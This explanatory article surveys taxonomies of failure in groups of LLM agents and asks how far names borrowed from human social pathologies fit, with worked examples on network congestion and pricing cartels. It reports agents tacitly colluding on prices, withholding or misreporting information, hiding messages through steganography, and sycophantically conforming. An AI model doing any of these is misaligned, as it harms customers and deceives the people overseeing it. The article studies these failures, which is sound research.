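# Failure taxonomies for groups of AI agents and the comparison with human social pathologies

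## AI agent groups and the argument from human groups

A failure taxonomy for groups of AI agents classifies the ways in which several AI programs, working together or against one another, produce bad results, and gives rules for telling them apart. Researchers have taken many of the names for these failures from human society, such as cartels, herding, groupthink, free-riding and turf wars. Calling two pricing programs a cartel suggests that what economists know about cartels, including how to break them up, also applies to the programs. That may be true, but it has to be shown with evidence other than the shared name.

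### Models, agents and groups

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what text is likely to follow. It learns to do this from an enormous body of human writing, and further training makes it follow instructions. The input text, called the prompt, can include an instruction, a role ("review this code for security faults"), background documents and a record of the work so far. The same model can work as a translator or a tax adviser, depending on the prompt.

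An agent is a program that uses a language model to work on a task over several steps and can act or send messages. The program runs the model, carries out the action the output specifies (such as a web search, a file edit or a payment), adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again, until the task is complete or it reaches a limit.

Training a leading model is very expensive but duplicating it is easy, so developers can spread the cost of training over millions of instances (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2025). Agents that run on the same model are copies of one another, even when their prompts give them different jobs and names, and human groups have no real equivalent to this.

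An agent group is a set of agents whose actions or messages affect one another, whether they cooperate or compete. In a software team, for example, one agent plans a new feature, another writes the code and a third reviews it. In a market, each agent sets prices for a different competing shop. A company might also use a panel of five agents to assess job applications, with each agent reading the file, seeing the others' comments and voting.

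Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, would not call the software team a "society", because a planner and a reviewer have no objectives apart from the shared one, whereas a profit-maximising agent in a market does. This matters for the comparison with people because much of the social science of group failure concerns people whose interests conflict, and a software team of agents may have no conflicting interests.

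### How a group fails when no member does

Suppose the customer never mentioned a requirement, so the plan omits it. The coding agent implements the plan and the reviewer confirms that the code matches it, but the product is useless. In the market, each pricing agent may settle on matching its rivals' prices because undercutting them starts a price war. The shopkeepers are satisfied, but their customers overpay. On the panel, the first comment may sway the other four votes. If the five panelists are copies of the same agent, they may also overlook the same thing without influencing one another.

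Jensen and Lesser (2002), in *Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents*, formalised the problem. Each agent *i* has a local performance *P<sub>i</sub>*, the system has a performance *P<sub>S</sub>*, and both depend on the state of all the agents and their environment. Designers usually assume that if the performance of all other agents stays the same, an improvement in one agent's performance improves the system's. Jensen and Lesser call this the local improvement assumption. It is necessarily true when system performance is the sum of the local performances, but in a group the other agents' performance often changes. Jensen and Lesser define a social pathology as a system behaviour in which two or more agents interact so that local improvements fail to improve the system's performance. They exclude simpler cases, such as a computer virus or a badly designed measure of local performance.

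Jensen and Lesser give the example of ten agents sharing a processor with 100 units of capacity. Each agent needs 8 units of useful computation, and switching between agents uses 2 units per agent. Switching therefore takes 20 units and leaves 80, exactly what the ten agents need. If an eleventh agent joins, switching takes 22 units and leaves 78. If the agents share this equally, each gets about 7.1 units. The newcomer gains 7.1, the other ten together lose 9.1, and the system as a whole loses 2. The newcomer has no fault to repair. Jensen and Lesser observe that making agents fully independent of one another would rule out such cases, but would also remove the reason for having a group.

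Hammond and colleagues sort group failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They make the corresponding point about safety. Agents that each serve their owner faithfully can still end up in conflict if their owners' interests diverge, and errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound across a network.

A human social pathology is a recurring harmful pattern in a group that can arise without any member intending it. Social scientists have described many of these, and researchers most often look for the following ones in AI agents.

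- Tacit collusion: rivals keep prices above the competitive level without the explicit agreement that makes a cartel.
- Information cascade, one form of herding: people deciding in sequence rationally ignore their own evidence because of what earlier deciders chose.
- Conformity: a member shifts towards the majority further than the majority's evidence warrants.
- Groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term: a cohesive group decides badly because its members wish for unanimity.
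- Failure on a hidden profile: the right answer would appear only if members pooled facts that each holds alone, and they do not pool them.
- Free-riding: a member enjoys a shared benefit and leaves its cost to others.
- Tragedy of the commons: each user gains by taking more of a shared resource, until the resource yields less for everyone.
- Turf war: departments defend their own territory at the expense of the organisation.
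- Rigid roles: members keep to their assigned part when the situation calls for something else.

### Where the comparison came from

The comparison is older than language models. In the early 1990s, "distributed AI" meant groups of programs that divided a problem among themselves while sharing processors, memory and communication channels. Turner (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons and Distributed AI Systems*, warned that rational agents using a shared resource near its capacity would ruin it, much as herdsmen overgraze a common pasture in Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay. Turner also took remedies from the human literature: conventions, privatising the resource, and coercion that the users have agreed to. He expected experiments with programs to help in turn with managing fisheries and rainforests.

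Hogg (1995), in *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems*, showed that public-goods problems, where everyone can enjoy a common good regardless of who contributed, can arise even among programs designed for a single overall goal. One cause is conflicting incentives. Another is that each program acts on local information that may be uncertain and out of date, which can leave the group with the same result as free-riding even when no program is free-riding.

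By 2002 Jensen and Lesser had listed four pathologies, the first of which was the tragedy of the commons. In lock-in, agents gain by conforming to a prevailing standard, but the group loses the diversity it would need if conditions changed. Cycling is a round of changes, each prompting the next, that uses up resources and leaves nobody better off, as in an arms race. Blocking occurs when an agent occupies a role that a better arrangement would give to another. Jensen and Lesser remark that sociologists call the outcome of lock-in "groupthink" and economists sometimes call it "monopoly". The use of "groupthink" is rather loose, because Janis's term requires a close-knit group whose members want to agree. Programs that adopt the majority's file format for compatibility meet neither condition.

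Unlike those programs, today's agents use models that learned from human writing. Hammond and colleagues list undesirable dispositions learned from human data among the risks of agent groups. A human-like pattern among agents is therefore less surprising than it would have been in 1993. It is also harder to interpret, since it could come from the agents' interaction or directly from the models' training text.

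### What an argument by analogy needs

Reasoning from human groups to groups of AI agents is arguing by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form of such arguments: a source *S* resembles a target *T* in certain known respects, and *S* has a further feature *Q*, so *T* also has *Q* or something like it. Here the human group is the source and the agent group is the target. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and often such an argument shows only that an idea is worth testing.

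In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments from analogy in two columns, one for the source domain and one for the target. Similarities run horizontally between the columns. The relations that make each domain work, especially causal ones, run vertically within each column. Hesse sorted the entries by what people know about them, using terms that partly go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of the source's features that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the target, and the argument's conclusion is always drawn from these features.

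The strength of an argument from analogy depends on how relevant the similarities and differences are, so it cannot be judged by counting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example from Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments do. Hesse tied relevance to causes. On her account, the feature carried over must be causally linked, in the source domain, to the features that the two domains share, and no essential difference between the domains may be known. Physicists once understood heat by analogy with the flow of a fluid. In Hesse's view, the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

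Hesse's causal condition is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. He knew of no causal link between these properties and the fluid's attraction to metal points, but he still had good grounds for asking for an experiment to test whether points attract lightning. Other analogies have misled people for years. Some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as tuning forks and searched the spectra of light for musical harmonics, until quantum theory gave a different explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a worse possibility, in which an unproductive analogy becomes entrenched because researchers construct data to fit it. This is a real risk in research on agent groups, because someone who expects groupthink can easily write a task or prompt that allows hardly any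 other outcome.

### The extrapolator's circle

Even if the analogy is causal and nobody knows of an essential difference, there is still the philosopher Daniel Steel's problem of extrapolation, which is how to apply a causal finding from a studied population to another that differs from it in ways that may matter. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, reviews Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* with research on language models in mind. Extrapolation is useful only when the target is hard to study, but knowing that the source and target are alike in the relevant respects seems to require having studied the target already. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, puts this circle in symbols. If *X* causes *Y* through *Z* in population A, a researcher can justify the same conclusion for population B by checking that *X* leads to *Z* and *Z* leads to *Y* in B. But those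 checks are enough to establish the conclusion for B, so the evidence from A is superfluous.

Steel's solution is to compare only the stages of the process where a difference is likely to occur and likely to matter. His main example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers may not feed it to people to find out which animal they resemble, so they compared how the three species break it down. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The rat was therefore the better guide to humans, and researchers could establish this without observing the whole process in people.

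Khosrowi separates three levels at which two populations can differ. A variable may take different values. For example, one district may have better teachers than another and so benefit more from smaller classes. An influence may differ in strength or direction, as when extra tuition helps pupils in one place but harms them in another through stigma. Or the causal pathway may be missing from one population. Adjusting for different values helps little if the populations differ at the two deeper levels. He also doubts that Steel's method helps much in predicting the effect of something that has not yet happened in the target population, at least with the statistical data economists prefer.

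This circularity is less of a problem for AI agents than in medicine, because an experimenter can study agent groups directly and run the same agent market hundreds of times. It is a bigger problem for groups that do not exist yet, such as larger groups of newer models doing real work, and those are the groups for which people most want to borrow from social science.

### Three kinds of match

Hesse distinguishes similarities from causes, and Steel distinguishes a causal finding from the process behind it. These distinctions lead to three questions about any pathology borrowed from human groups and applied to groups of AI agents.

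An outcome match means that agents and people end in the same bad result, whatever the cause. It is a horizontal similarity in Hesse's sense, and it justifies little more than using the name of the human pathology as a description.

A condition match means that a result grows or shrinks under the same changes in agents as in people. To establish one, experimenters have to vary something, such as group size or the amount of communication, and they need a human baseline, meaning results from people doing the same task under the same conditions. In *Internet Congestion* (Friedman and Huberman, 2005), people and automated players competed for downloads in one congested network, with a charge for waiting time. Some of the people earned considerably more than the bots, a difference that separate studies could easily have hidden. Varying only one condition can also mislead. *Collective Cognition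 in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews evidence that densely connected human groups do best on easy problems, while sparsely connected groups do better on hard ones because they keep more solutions in play. A comparison that used only easy problems would get the direction wrong for hard ones.

Two cases are a process match if the same causal process produces the result in human and AI groups. This kind of match matters most for remedies, since a remedy that acts on one step of a process can work only where that step exists. Whether two cases match depends on how finely the process is described. For example, "each imitates the others" may fit both people and agents even where "each fears embarrassment" fits only people.

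The three do not always occur together. Two different processes may respond alike to the same change. The same process may also respond differently in two groups if the strengths of its influences differ between them, as in Khosrowi's second level.

### A traffic jam and a congested network

In October 1986 the rate at which data travelled between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. The engineer Van Jacobson set out to learn why. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, describes the first of a series of "congestion collapses" on the internet. The resemblance to a traffic jam is obvious, and Princeton CITP's *Congestion Control and the Tragedy of the Commons*, a blog post from the university's technology-policy centre, develops it at some length. In Hesse's columns it looks like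 this:

| Motorway | Computer network | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Cars share a road of limited capacity | Packets of data share links of limited capacity | Positive |
| Past a certain point, more cars entering means fewer getting through | The same holds for packets | Positive |
| A late car is still one car | The sender may transmit a late packet again | Negative |
| Drivers decide when to set out | Software decides when to send | Negative |
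| A charge for use can thin out the traffic | Unknown until somebody tries it | Neutral |

The outcomes match, and so does the most important condition, load. Jacobson takes from queueing theory the rule that delay and its variation grow roughly as 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the arrival rate divided by the departure rate. That factor is 4 at three-quarters of capacity and 10 at nine-tenths. Cars at a toll booth also wait longer as the booth nears its limit. Engineers borrowed the name "rush-hour effect" to describe how a network saturates easily and recovers slowly.

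Congestion builds up differently on a computer network than on a road. A sending computer waits for an acknowledgement of each packet and resends the packet if none arrives in time. The suggested timer setting worked for loads of up to about 30 per cent. Above that, computers began to resend packets that were only late, which added to the load and made more packets late. In one recorded connection, these repeats wasted 65 per cent of the available bandwidth, and some data was sent five times. Jacobson models the load in each interval as *L<sub>i</sub>* = *N* + γ*L*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, where *N* is new traffic and γ is the effect of what the previous interval left over. If γ exceeds 1, the queue grows exponentially. On a road γ cannot exceed 1, because a car left over from the last interval counts only once.

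His remedies follow from the process. He gave computers a better timer and a rule to halve the data they keep in transit whenever a packet times out, then increase it slowly. The timer remedy does not apply to drivers, who have no such timer.

*Social Dilemmas and Internet Congestion* (Huberman and Lukose, 1997) also offers a human explanation of network congestion. Users do not pay in proportion to their use, so it appears rational for each to consume bandwidth greedily. This is the tragedy of the commons, and the textbook remedy is to charge for use. But self-interest does not predict one behavior that a Princeton CITP post points out: virtually everyone's computer slows down for the sake of others, although this is voluntary and a selfish user would skip it. One suggested reason is that most people use whatever software they are given, and its maker has an interest in a working network,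 but the post finds neither this nor any other explanation adequate.

Selfish users and retransmission timers that are too short can therefore cause the same congestion on the same network. An engineer in 1986 who compared the network to a common pasture, and so charged for bandwidth, might have reduced traffic somewhat, but every computer would still have been resending packets that were already on their way.

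## How taxonomies of group failure are built

How people classify a failure affects which remedy they try. The internet congestion of 1986, for example, came from badly set timers, which charging for bandwidth would not have fixed. Four taxonomies of agent-group failure, published between February 2025 and March 2026, classify failures very differently. One starts from the agents' goals, another from records of failed runs, and the other two rely more openly on what people know about human teams and organisations.

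### Classifying by goals

Hammond and colleagues derive their three failure modes by asking whether the designers want the agents to cooperate or compete, and whether the agents' objectives are identical, partly shared or completely opposed.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same objective. Two agents have the same objective if they win or lose a prize as a team, but not if each wants the only prize for itself. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two versions of a language model, one trained further on American driving rules and the other on Indian rules. Under the American rules, drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and under the Indian rules, they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without the extra training.

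Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives differ but overlap. Formally, it is any outcome in which at least one agent could do better without any other doing worse. Examples include wars, lawsuits and exhausted fisheries.

Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as between firms that ought to compete. There is no category for agents that ought to cooperate but whose interests are completely opposed, because one can gain only what another loses.

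Sorting failures by goals also leads Hammond and colleagues to expect that miscoordination will become less of a problem as models get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing an objective that clashes with the common good.

They add seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that can lead to these failures largely regardless of the agents' goals:

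- Information asymmetries: some agents know things relevant to a joint decision that others do not, as when the seller of a used car knows more about it than the buyer.
- Network effects: a small change in a few agents, or in who is connected to whom, can change the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training, and people's choices about which agents to keep using, can favour harmful traits.
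- Destabilising dynamics: agents that keep adapting to one another can produce feedback loops and unpredictable swings.
- Commitment and trust: agents miss joint gains because they cannot make credible promises, or they use credible threats to extort.
- Emergent agency: the group as a whole has goals or abilities that no member has.
- Multi-agent security: groups create new kinds of attack and new weak points.

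Most of this comes from economics and game theory, which deal with the incentives of firms and states as well as individual people. It needs few assumptions about human psychology, so it carries over to AI agents fairly easily. In one respect it suits agents better than people, because a designer can give two agents exactly the same objective. Two footballers on the same side both want to win, but each may also want to score the goal. Miscoordination in the strict sense, where parties with the same objective fail to coordinate, is therefore probably more common among agents than among people.

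### Classifying failed runs

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built their taxonomy, MAST, using grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers form categories while studying the data instead of beforehand. Their data were traces, full records of what the agents wrote and did in a run. Six experts studied 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, until they found no new kinds of failure. Each expert spent over 20 hours on this.

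Three annotators then tested the draft definitions. In each of three rounds they labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements, and rewrote, merged or removed categories. They ended with 14 failure modes in three groups.

| Group | Failure mode | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
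| | Repeating completed steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against the agent's own reasoning | 13.2% |
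| Task verification | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | Missing or incomplete checks | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect checks | 9.1% |

A run can contain several failures, and the percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all the failures found, not of runs. In the published dataset, *MAD*, each run has a yes-or-no label for every failure mode.

The dataset covers 1,642 runs on seven software frameworks for groups of agents, with tasks that included coding, mathematics and general assistance. Labelling the traces by hand would have been slow and expensive, so Cemri and colleagues used o1, an OpenAI model, and gave it the definitions and some examples labelled by people.

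They measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa. Two people who label the same runs will sometimes agree by luck, and kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the proportion of labels on which the annotators agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers "yes". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction is large here because most failure modes are absent from most runs, so two annotators who nearly always answered "no" would nearly always agree. The model's labels matched the human ones 94 per cent of the time, but its kappa was 0.77. From these two figures, the agreement expected by chance is about 74 per cent. The model also missed 23 per cent of the failures people had marked. The human annotators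 reached a kappa of 0.88 among themselves in the final rounds.

A single agent could commit most of the failures in the table. Repeated steps, missed stopping points, disobeyed task specifications and actions that contradict the agent's reasoning make up 53 per cent of the total. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input require a second agent, and they make up less than 3 per cent. Hammond and colleagues leave out any risk that could arise in much the same way with one AI system, so their taxonomy would exclude a large part of what MAST counts. The runs used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the shares may be different today.

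Cemri and colleagues use research on people mainly to interpret their results. They cite the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) to argue that an organisation of capable people can fail catastrophically if its structure is flawed. They also cite studies in which sound organisational design prevented such failures in high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. They conjecture that agent groups are similar and that better models alone will not fix them.

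They tested this on ChatDev, which simulates a software company with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. First they rewrote the role descriptions so that only a superior could end a discussion and the reviewer looked for faults specific to the task. The success rate rose from 25 to 34.4 per cent. In a separate redesign, work continued until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that every review comment had been dealt with, up to a maximum number of rounds. With the same underlying model, this raised the rate to 40.6 per cent. But there were only 32 tasks, and the rates correspond to 8, 11 and 13 successes. In a group that solved mathematics problems, a new division of roles helped significantly with one model but not with another. So organisation seems to matter, at least sometimes. But these results don't show that ChatDev fails for the same reasons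 as companies, and it resembles a company because its designers built it that way.

### Classifying by resemblance to people

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) is written for organisations that control all the agents they deploy. Reid and colleagues chose the six failure modes they considered most important in that setting and illustrated each with an invented case.

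- Cascading reliability failures: one agent makes an unexpected error and the others build on it. A forecasting agent misreads a chart and reports 105,000 units instead of 10,500, and other agents order materials, rearrange the factory and book lorries accordingly.
- Inter-agent communication failures: a message loses or changes its meaning. An agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", and an agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean "repaired".
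- Monoculture collapse: agents built on the same or similar models fail on the same inputs. Five fraud detectors all miss the same new scheme.
- Conformity bias: agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. A panel planning a product launch falls in behind the first agent's enthusiasm for social media.
- Deficient theory of mind: an agent makes wrong assumptions about what others know, want or will do. One agent orders extra stock to meet a surge in demand, while another raises prices and kills the demand.
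- Mixed motive dynamics: agents pursue their own targets at the organisation's expense. An agent responsible for keeping goods in stock splits its orders to stay under a spending limit that a cash-saving agent has imposed.

Reid and colleagues observe that these failures often resemble those of human teams but can be more common among agents. A person who received the forecast of 105,000 units might well question it, but an agent will typically accept it.

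*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) organises its taxonomy around the comparison with humans. Three categories mirror failures of human organisations, and a fourth holds the rest of the 15 risks.

| Category | Comparison with people | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive exploitation and strategic manipulation | People form coalitions, manage information to their advantage and capture scarce resources | Tacit collusion; priority monopolisation (a few agents repeatedly take the cheap resource); competitive task avoidance (agents leave costly work to others); strategic information withholding or misreporting; information asymmetry exploitation (an agent uses private knowledge of the other side's limits in bargaining) |
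| Collective-cognition failures and biased aggregation | Early or confident opinions drown out minority expertise | Majority sway bias; authority deference bias |
| Adaptive governance failures | Effective teams stop to clarify, renegotiate, replan or call in a mediator | Non-convergence without an arbitrator; over-adherence to initial instructions; architecturally induced clarification failure (the agent that divides up the work overlooks an ambiguity in the request); role allocation failure (agents duplicate work); role stability under incentive pressure (agents abandon their roles for rewards) |
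| Others | None given | Competitive resource overreach; steganography (hiding messages in innocent-looking text); semantic drift in sequential handoffs (meaning changes as agents pass work along) |

The first two categories compare agent failures with things that go wrong among people, such as coalitions and suppressed minorities. The third compares agents with competent human teams, which clarify, renegotiate and call in a mediator. The agents fail because they do not do these things. "Others" also includes failures known among people. Resource overreach looks much like overgrazing, and Hammond and colleagues compare the corruption of messages in a network to the children's game of telephone.

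Huang and colleagues built a simulation for each of 15 risks and used a fixed rule to decide whether the risk had occurred. They repeated each simulation under different conditions, for example changing which agents could send messages to which. They therefore chose their categories before gathering evidence, whereas MAST's categories were drawn from the evidence. A simulation designed around tacit collusion can establish that agents sometimes collude, but not that these 15 risks cause the most trouble in practice.

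### Two cases in four taxonomies

In one hypothetical case, several agents set prices for competing shops. They exchange no messages, but each learns to match the others' high prices. In another, an agent gives a wrong answer to a problem, two more agents agree with it, and a reviewer that has seen all three answers approves it because they match.

| Taxonomy | Sellers match prices | Reviewer approves a wrong answer |
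|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | Collusion | Miscoordination, with network effects as a risk factor |
| Cemri and colleagues | No category | Incorrect checks |
| Reid and colleagues | Outside their scope | Conformity bias |
| Huang and colleagues | Tacit collusion | Majority sway bias |

MAST has no category for the sellers because Cemri and colleagues define a failure as a run in which the system does not achieve its intended objectives. An agent told to maximise a shop's profit has achieved its objective here. An annotator could read its whole trace and find none of MAST's 14 failure modes, since the harm falls on customers, who are not part of the system. Hammond and colleagues can classify the case because they ask whether anyone wanted the agents to cooperate. But somebody still has to decide whose wishes count, and a shopkeeper and a competition authority may disagree. Reid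 and colleagues exclude open markets, but they mention collusion among their mixed-motive dynamics, so they could classify a similar case inside one company, where two divisions' agents keep prices high for a third division.

Every taxonomy has a category that covers the reviewer's case, but the fit is sometimes poor. Hammond and colleagues define miscoordination as the extent to which agents with a common goal fall short of the best result. The group has miscoordinated by that definition, although its problem is that the agents agreed too readily. Hammond and colleagues also list the spread of errors, under network effects, and that describes the case better.

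The MAST label records that the check was wrong but not why. In the example, the reviewer approves because the others agreed, but an annotator reading a real trace would see only that the approval followed the agreement. The reviewer might be a copy of the other agents and share their blind spot, which Reid and colleagues would call monoculture collapse. Or it might accept whatever it receives, as in a cascading reliability failure.

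An experiment could separate these explanations by changing what the reviewer sees, which isn't possible with a finished trace. If the reviewer still approves the answer when the other agents' agreement is hidden, a shared blind spot is likely. If it no longer approves, the experimenter can vary how many agents agree. A reviewer that trusts any input should be swayed about as much by one agent as by three, whereas Reid and colleagues expect pressure to conform to grow with the number of agents that agree.

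*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports difficulty fitting similar cases into MAST. In one case, a correct minority view collapsed under criticism from other agents, which the paper classifies as inter-agent misalignment. In another, later agents in a sequence turned weak evidence into a confident probability, which it classifies under verification. In a third, the group moved towards a midpoint as it sought consensus, and no single mode fitted cleanly. The paper gives 2.4 as the nearest mode and describes it as agents reaching different interpretations of the same target, but in MAST itself, mode 2.4 is withholding information.

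### Overlaps and failures without a human name

The taxonomies classify withholding information differently. MAST treats it as a failure mode regardless of motive, so an agent that never mentions the required username format counts. Huang and colleagues count it only if the agent withholds or distorts information for its own benefit. Hammond and colleagues treat unequal information as a risk factor that can lead to any of several failures. Reid and colleagues would class withholding as deficient theory of mind if the agent did not realise that others needed the information, and as mixed motive dynamics if it kept quiet for its own advantage. A total for "information withholding" across studies would therefore probably combine different phenomena.

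Categories within a single taxonomy also overlap. Reid and colleagues use the "stable" substation to illustrate a communication failure, but the grid agent also failed to anticipate how another agent would understand the word, which is part of their definition of deficient theory of mind. In MAST, information can be missing because an agent withheld it, ignored another agent or lost the conversation history. Cemri and colleagues found correlations of only 0.17 to 0.32 between their three groups of failure modes, which they take as a sign that the groups are distinct. However, correlations between individual modes reached 0.63, and they warn that a model used as an annotator may confuse modes with similar symptoms.

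Some of the failures have no familiar name in human society. An agent may lose the latest part of a conversation and carry on from an earlier point. It may restart a discussion without reason, or continue after finishing because it does not recognise the end. Forgetting and repetition in people are individual lapses rather than social pathologies. The term "monoculture" is also borrowed, but from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field of identical plants. Farming may be a better source for the term than human society, since no human team consists of copies of one person.

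### What a good taxonomy needs

Categories are less likely to overlap if they all sort failures by the same property. MAST's categories do not quite do this. "System design issues" refers to where a fault originated, while "task verification" refers to the kind of work that went wrong. If a reviewer approves a bad answer because the reviewer's instructions were vague, the failure belongs in both. Allowing several labels per run avoids an arbitrary choice, but the number of labels then depends partly on how finely the researchers divided each category. Hammond and colleagues accept overlap among their risk factors, noting that one conflict might begin with an information asymmetry, escalate through destabilising dynamics and continue for lack of trust.

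A taxonomy also needs definitions that different people apply in the same way. MAST's kappa of 0.88 is high, but it comes from three people who had spent about ten hours resolving their disagreements. Human annotators reached 0.79 on two frameworks that were not used to build the taxonomy, which is still good and is probably a better guide to how it works elsewhere. Models may be less consistent. In *MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite for agent groups, three additional models judged failures from each group's final response and the correct answer. They could disagree about the detailed causes even with identical inputs and definitions. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by using a fixed rule, but choosing the rule still takes judgement, such as deciding how high a price must be to count as collusion.

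The sample must also be large enough to include rare failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a taxonomy of 26 detailed labels, grouped under 11 narrower and 6 broader categories, from 3,211 failed runs. Random samples of 50 runs contained all the categories but only 81 per cent of the labels. Samples of 500 contained 95 per cent, and even samples of 2,000 occasionally missed a label. The slowest labels to appear included sycophancy (agreeing in order to please), poor information sharing and refusal to revise an opinion. These are among the labels that sound most like human social failings, so a small study could easily miss the failures that interest social scientists. MAST's categories are coarser, so its initial sample of 150 traces is less of a problem, but its developers do not claim to have found every failure.

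Separating causes from symptoms is harder. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026), a survey of qualitative analysis methods, classes MAST as describing themes in the data rather than explaining them. That seems right for the 14 labels, but Cemri and colleagues also offer explanations. For example, they attribute many inter-agent failures to agents' inability to work out what other agents need to know.

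Comparing failed runs with successful ones helps to show which labels matter. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) did this with MAST. With Gemini-3-Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71 per cent of failed runs but also in 59 per cent of successful ones, so some repetition may be part of exploring a problem. Incorrect checks appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. This larger gap does not show that incorrect checks caused the failures, because when a group with a reviewer delivers a wrong answer, the reviewer has usually approved something it should have rejected, and the label comes close to restating the outcome.

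Hammond and colleagues deal with the problem by listing risk factors separately from failures. Reid and colleagues deal with it for one important pair of categories, monoculture collapse and conformity bias, which can both end in a confident, unanimous mistake. In monoculture collapse, the agents would have made the mistake separately because of the system's design, whereas in conformity bias they influence one another. Both can be an outcome match with a human group that agrees on a wrong answer, but only conformity bias is a candidate for a process match with social pressure.

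### The case for familiar names

Reid and colleagues use human terms deliberately because, they argue, familiar concepts help people form a useful mental model of an unfamiliar system. When they write that agents "plan", they mean that the agents produce output that people would associate with planning if a person had produced it. They do not claim that the same mechanism produces it.

The reviewer example shows the practical advantage. A developer who reads "incorrect checks" will probably try to improve the reviewer, while one who reads "conformity bias" can draw on decades of research on people and will ask whether the reviewer saw the other answers before forming its own, how many agents agreed, and whether any agent was assigned to object. Reid and colleagues expect conformity to be more likely when no agent acts as a critic. Developers can test all of these hypotheses on agents with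 little effort.

Labels without a human source can be useful too. In a post written with IBM Research, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used the MAST failure modes to identify where agents handling IT incidents went wrong, which a single success rate cannot show.

Naming an agent failure after a human one can lead people to assume that it has the same cause. Reid and colleagues link conformity among agents to sycophancy, a tendency of language models to be too agreeable. A person who conforms for fear of looking foolish may answer honestly in private. Privacy might make no difference to a model that tends to agree with whatever is in its prompt, and the remedy would be to remove the other answers from the prompt. Reid and colleagues also warn against relying on intuitions about people when judging language models. A person who excels at physics is usually competent at mathematics, but a language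 model may not be.

Some names even imply a remedy. "Non-convergence without an arbitrator" suggests that the group needs an arbitrator, as a deadlocked committee might. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but an arbitrator is also an authority, and Huang and colleagues themselves say that agents may defer to an authority even when it is wrong.

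## Price collusion among selling agents

Competing sellers could all earn more by keeping their prices high together, but each could earn even more by slightly undercutting the others. Economists have a precise account of how cartels overcome this temptation, and researchers can check whether selling agents keep prices high in the same way.

### How a cartel holds together

Suppose *n* sellers offer the same product at the same cost, and every customer buys from the cheapest. A monopolist would earn a profit of *M* per round. If all the sellers charge the monopoly price and split the customers equally, each earns *M*/*n*. A seller that charges a penny less takes all the customers and earns almost *M*. With three sellers and an *M* of 30, undercutting earns a seller nearly 30 instead of 10.

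To make undercutting unprofitable, the other sellers have to detect the lower price and punish it, usually with a price war. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that fear of a price war can be enough to stop firms from making cuts that would pay in the short run. In the simplest version, which economists call a grim trigger, a single cut makes every seller price at cost for ever, so nobody makes a profit again.

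Whether this threat works depends on how much the sellers care about the future. Economists express this as a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1: a profit of 1 in the next round is worth δ today. Keeping to the cartel price is then worth

*M*/*n* + δ*M*/*n* + δ²*M*/*n* + … = (*M*/*n*) / (1 − δ)

Undercutting is worth *M* once and nothing afterwards. The cartel holds if the first amount is at least *M*, which simplifies to

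δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

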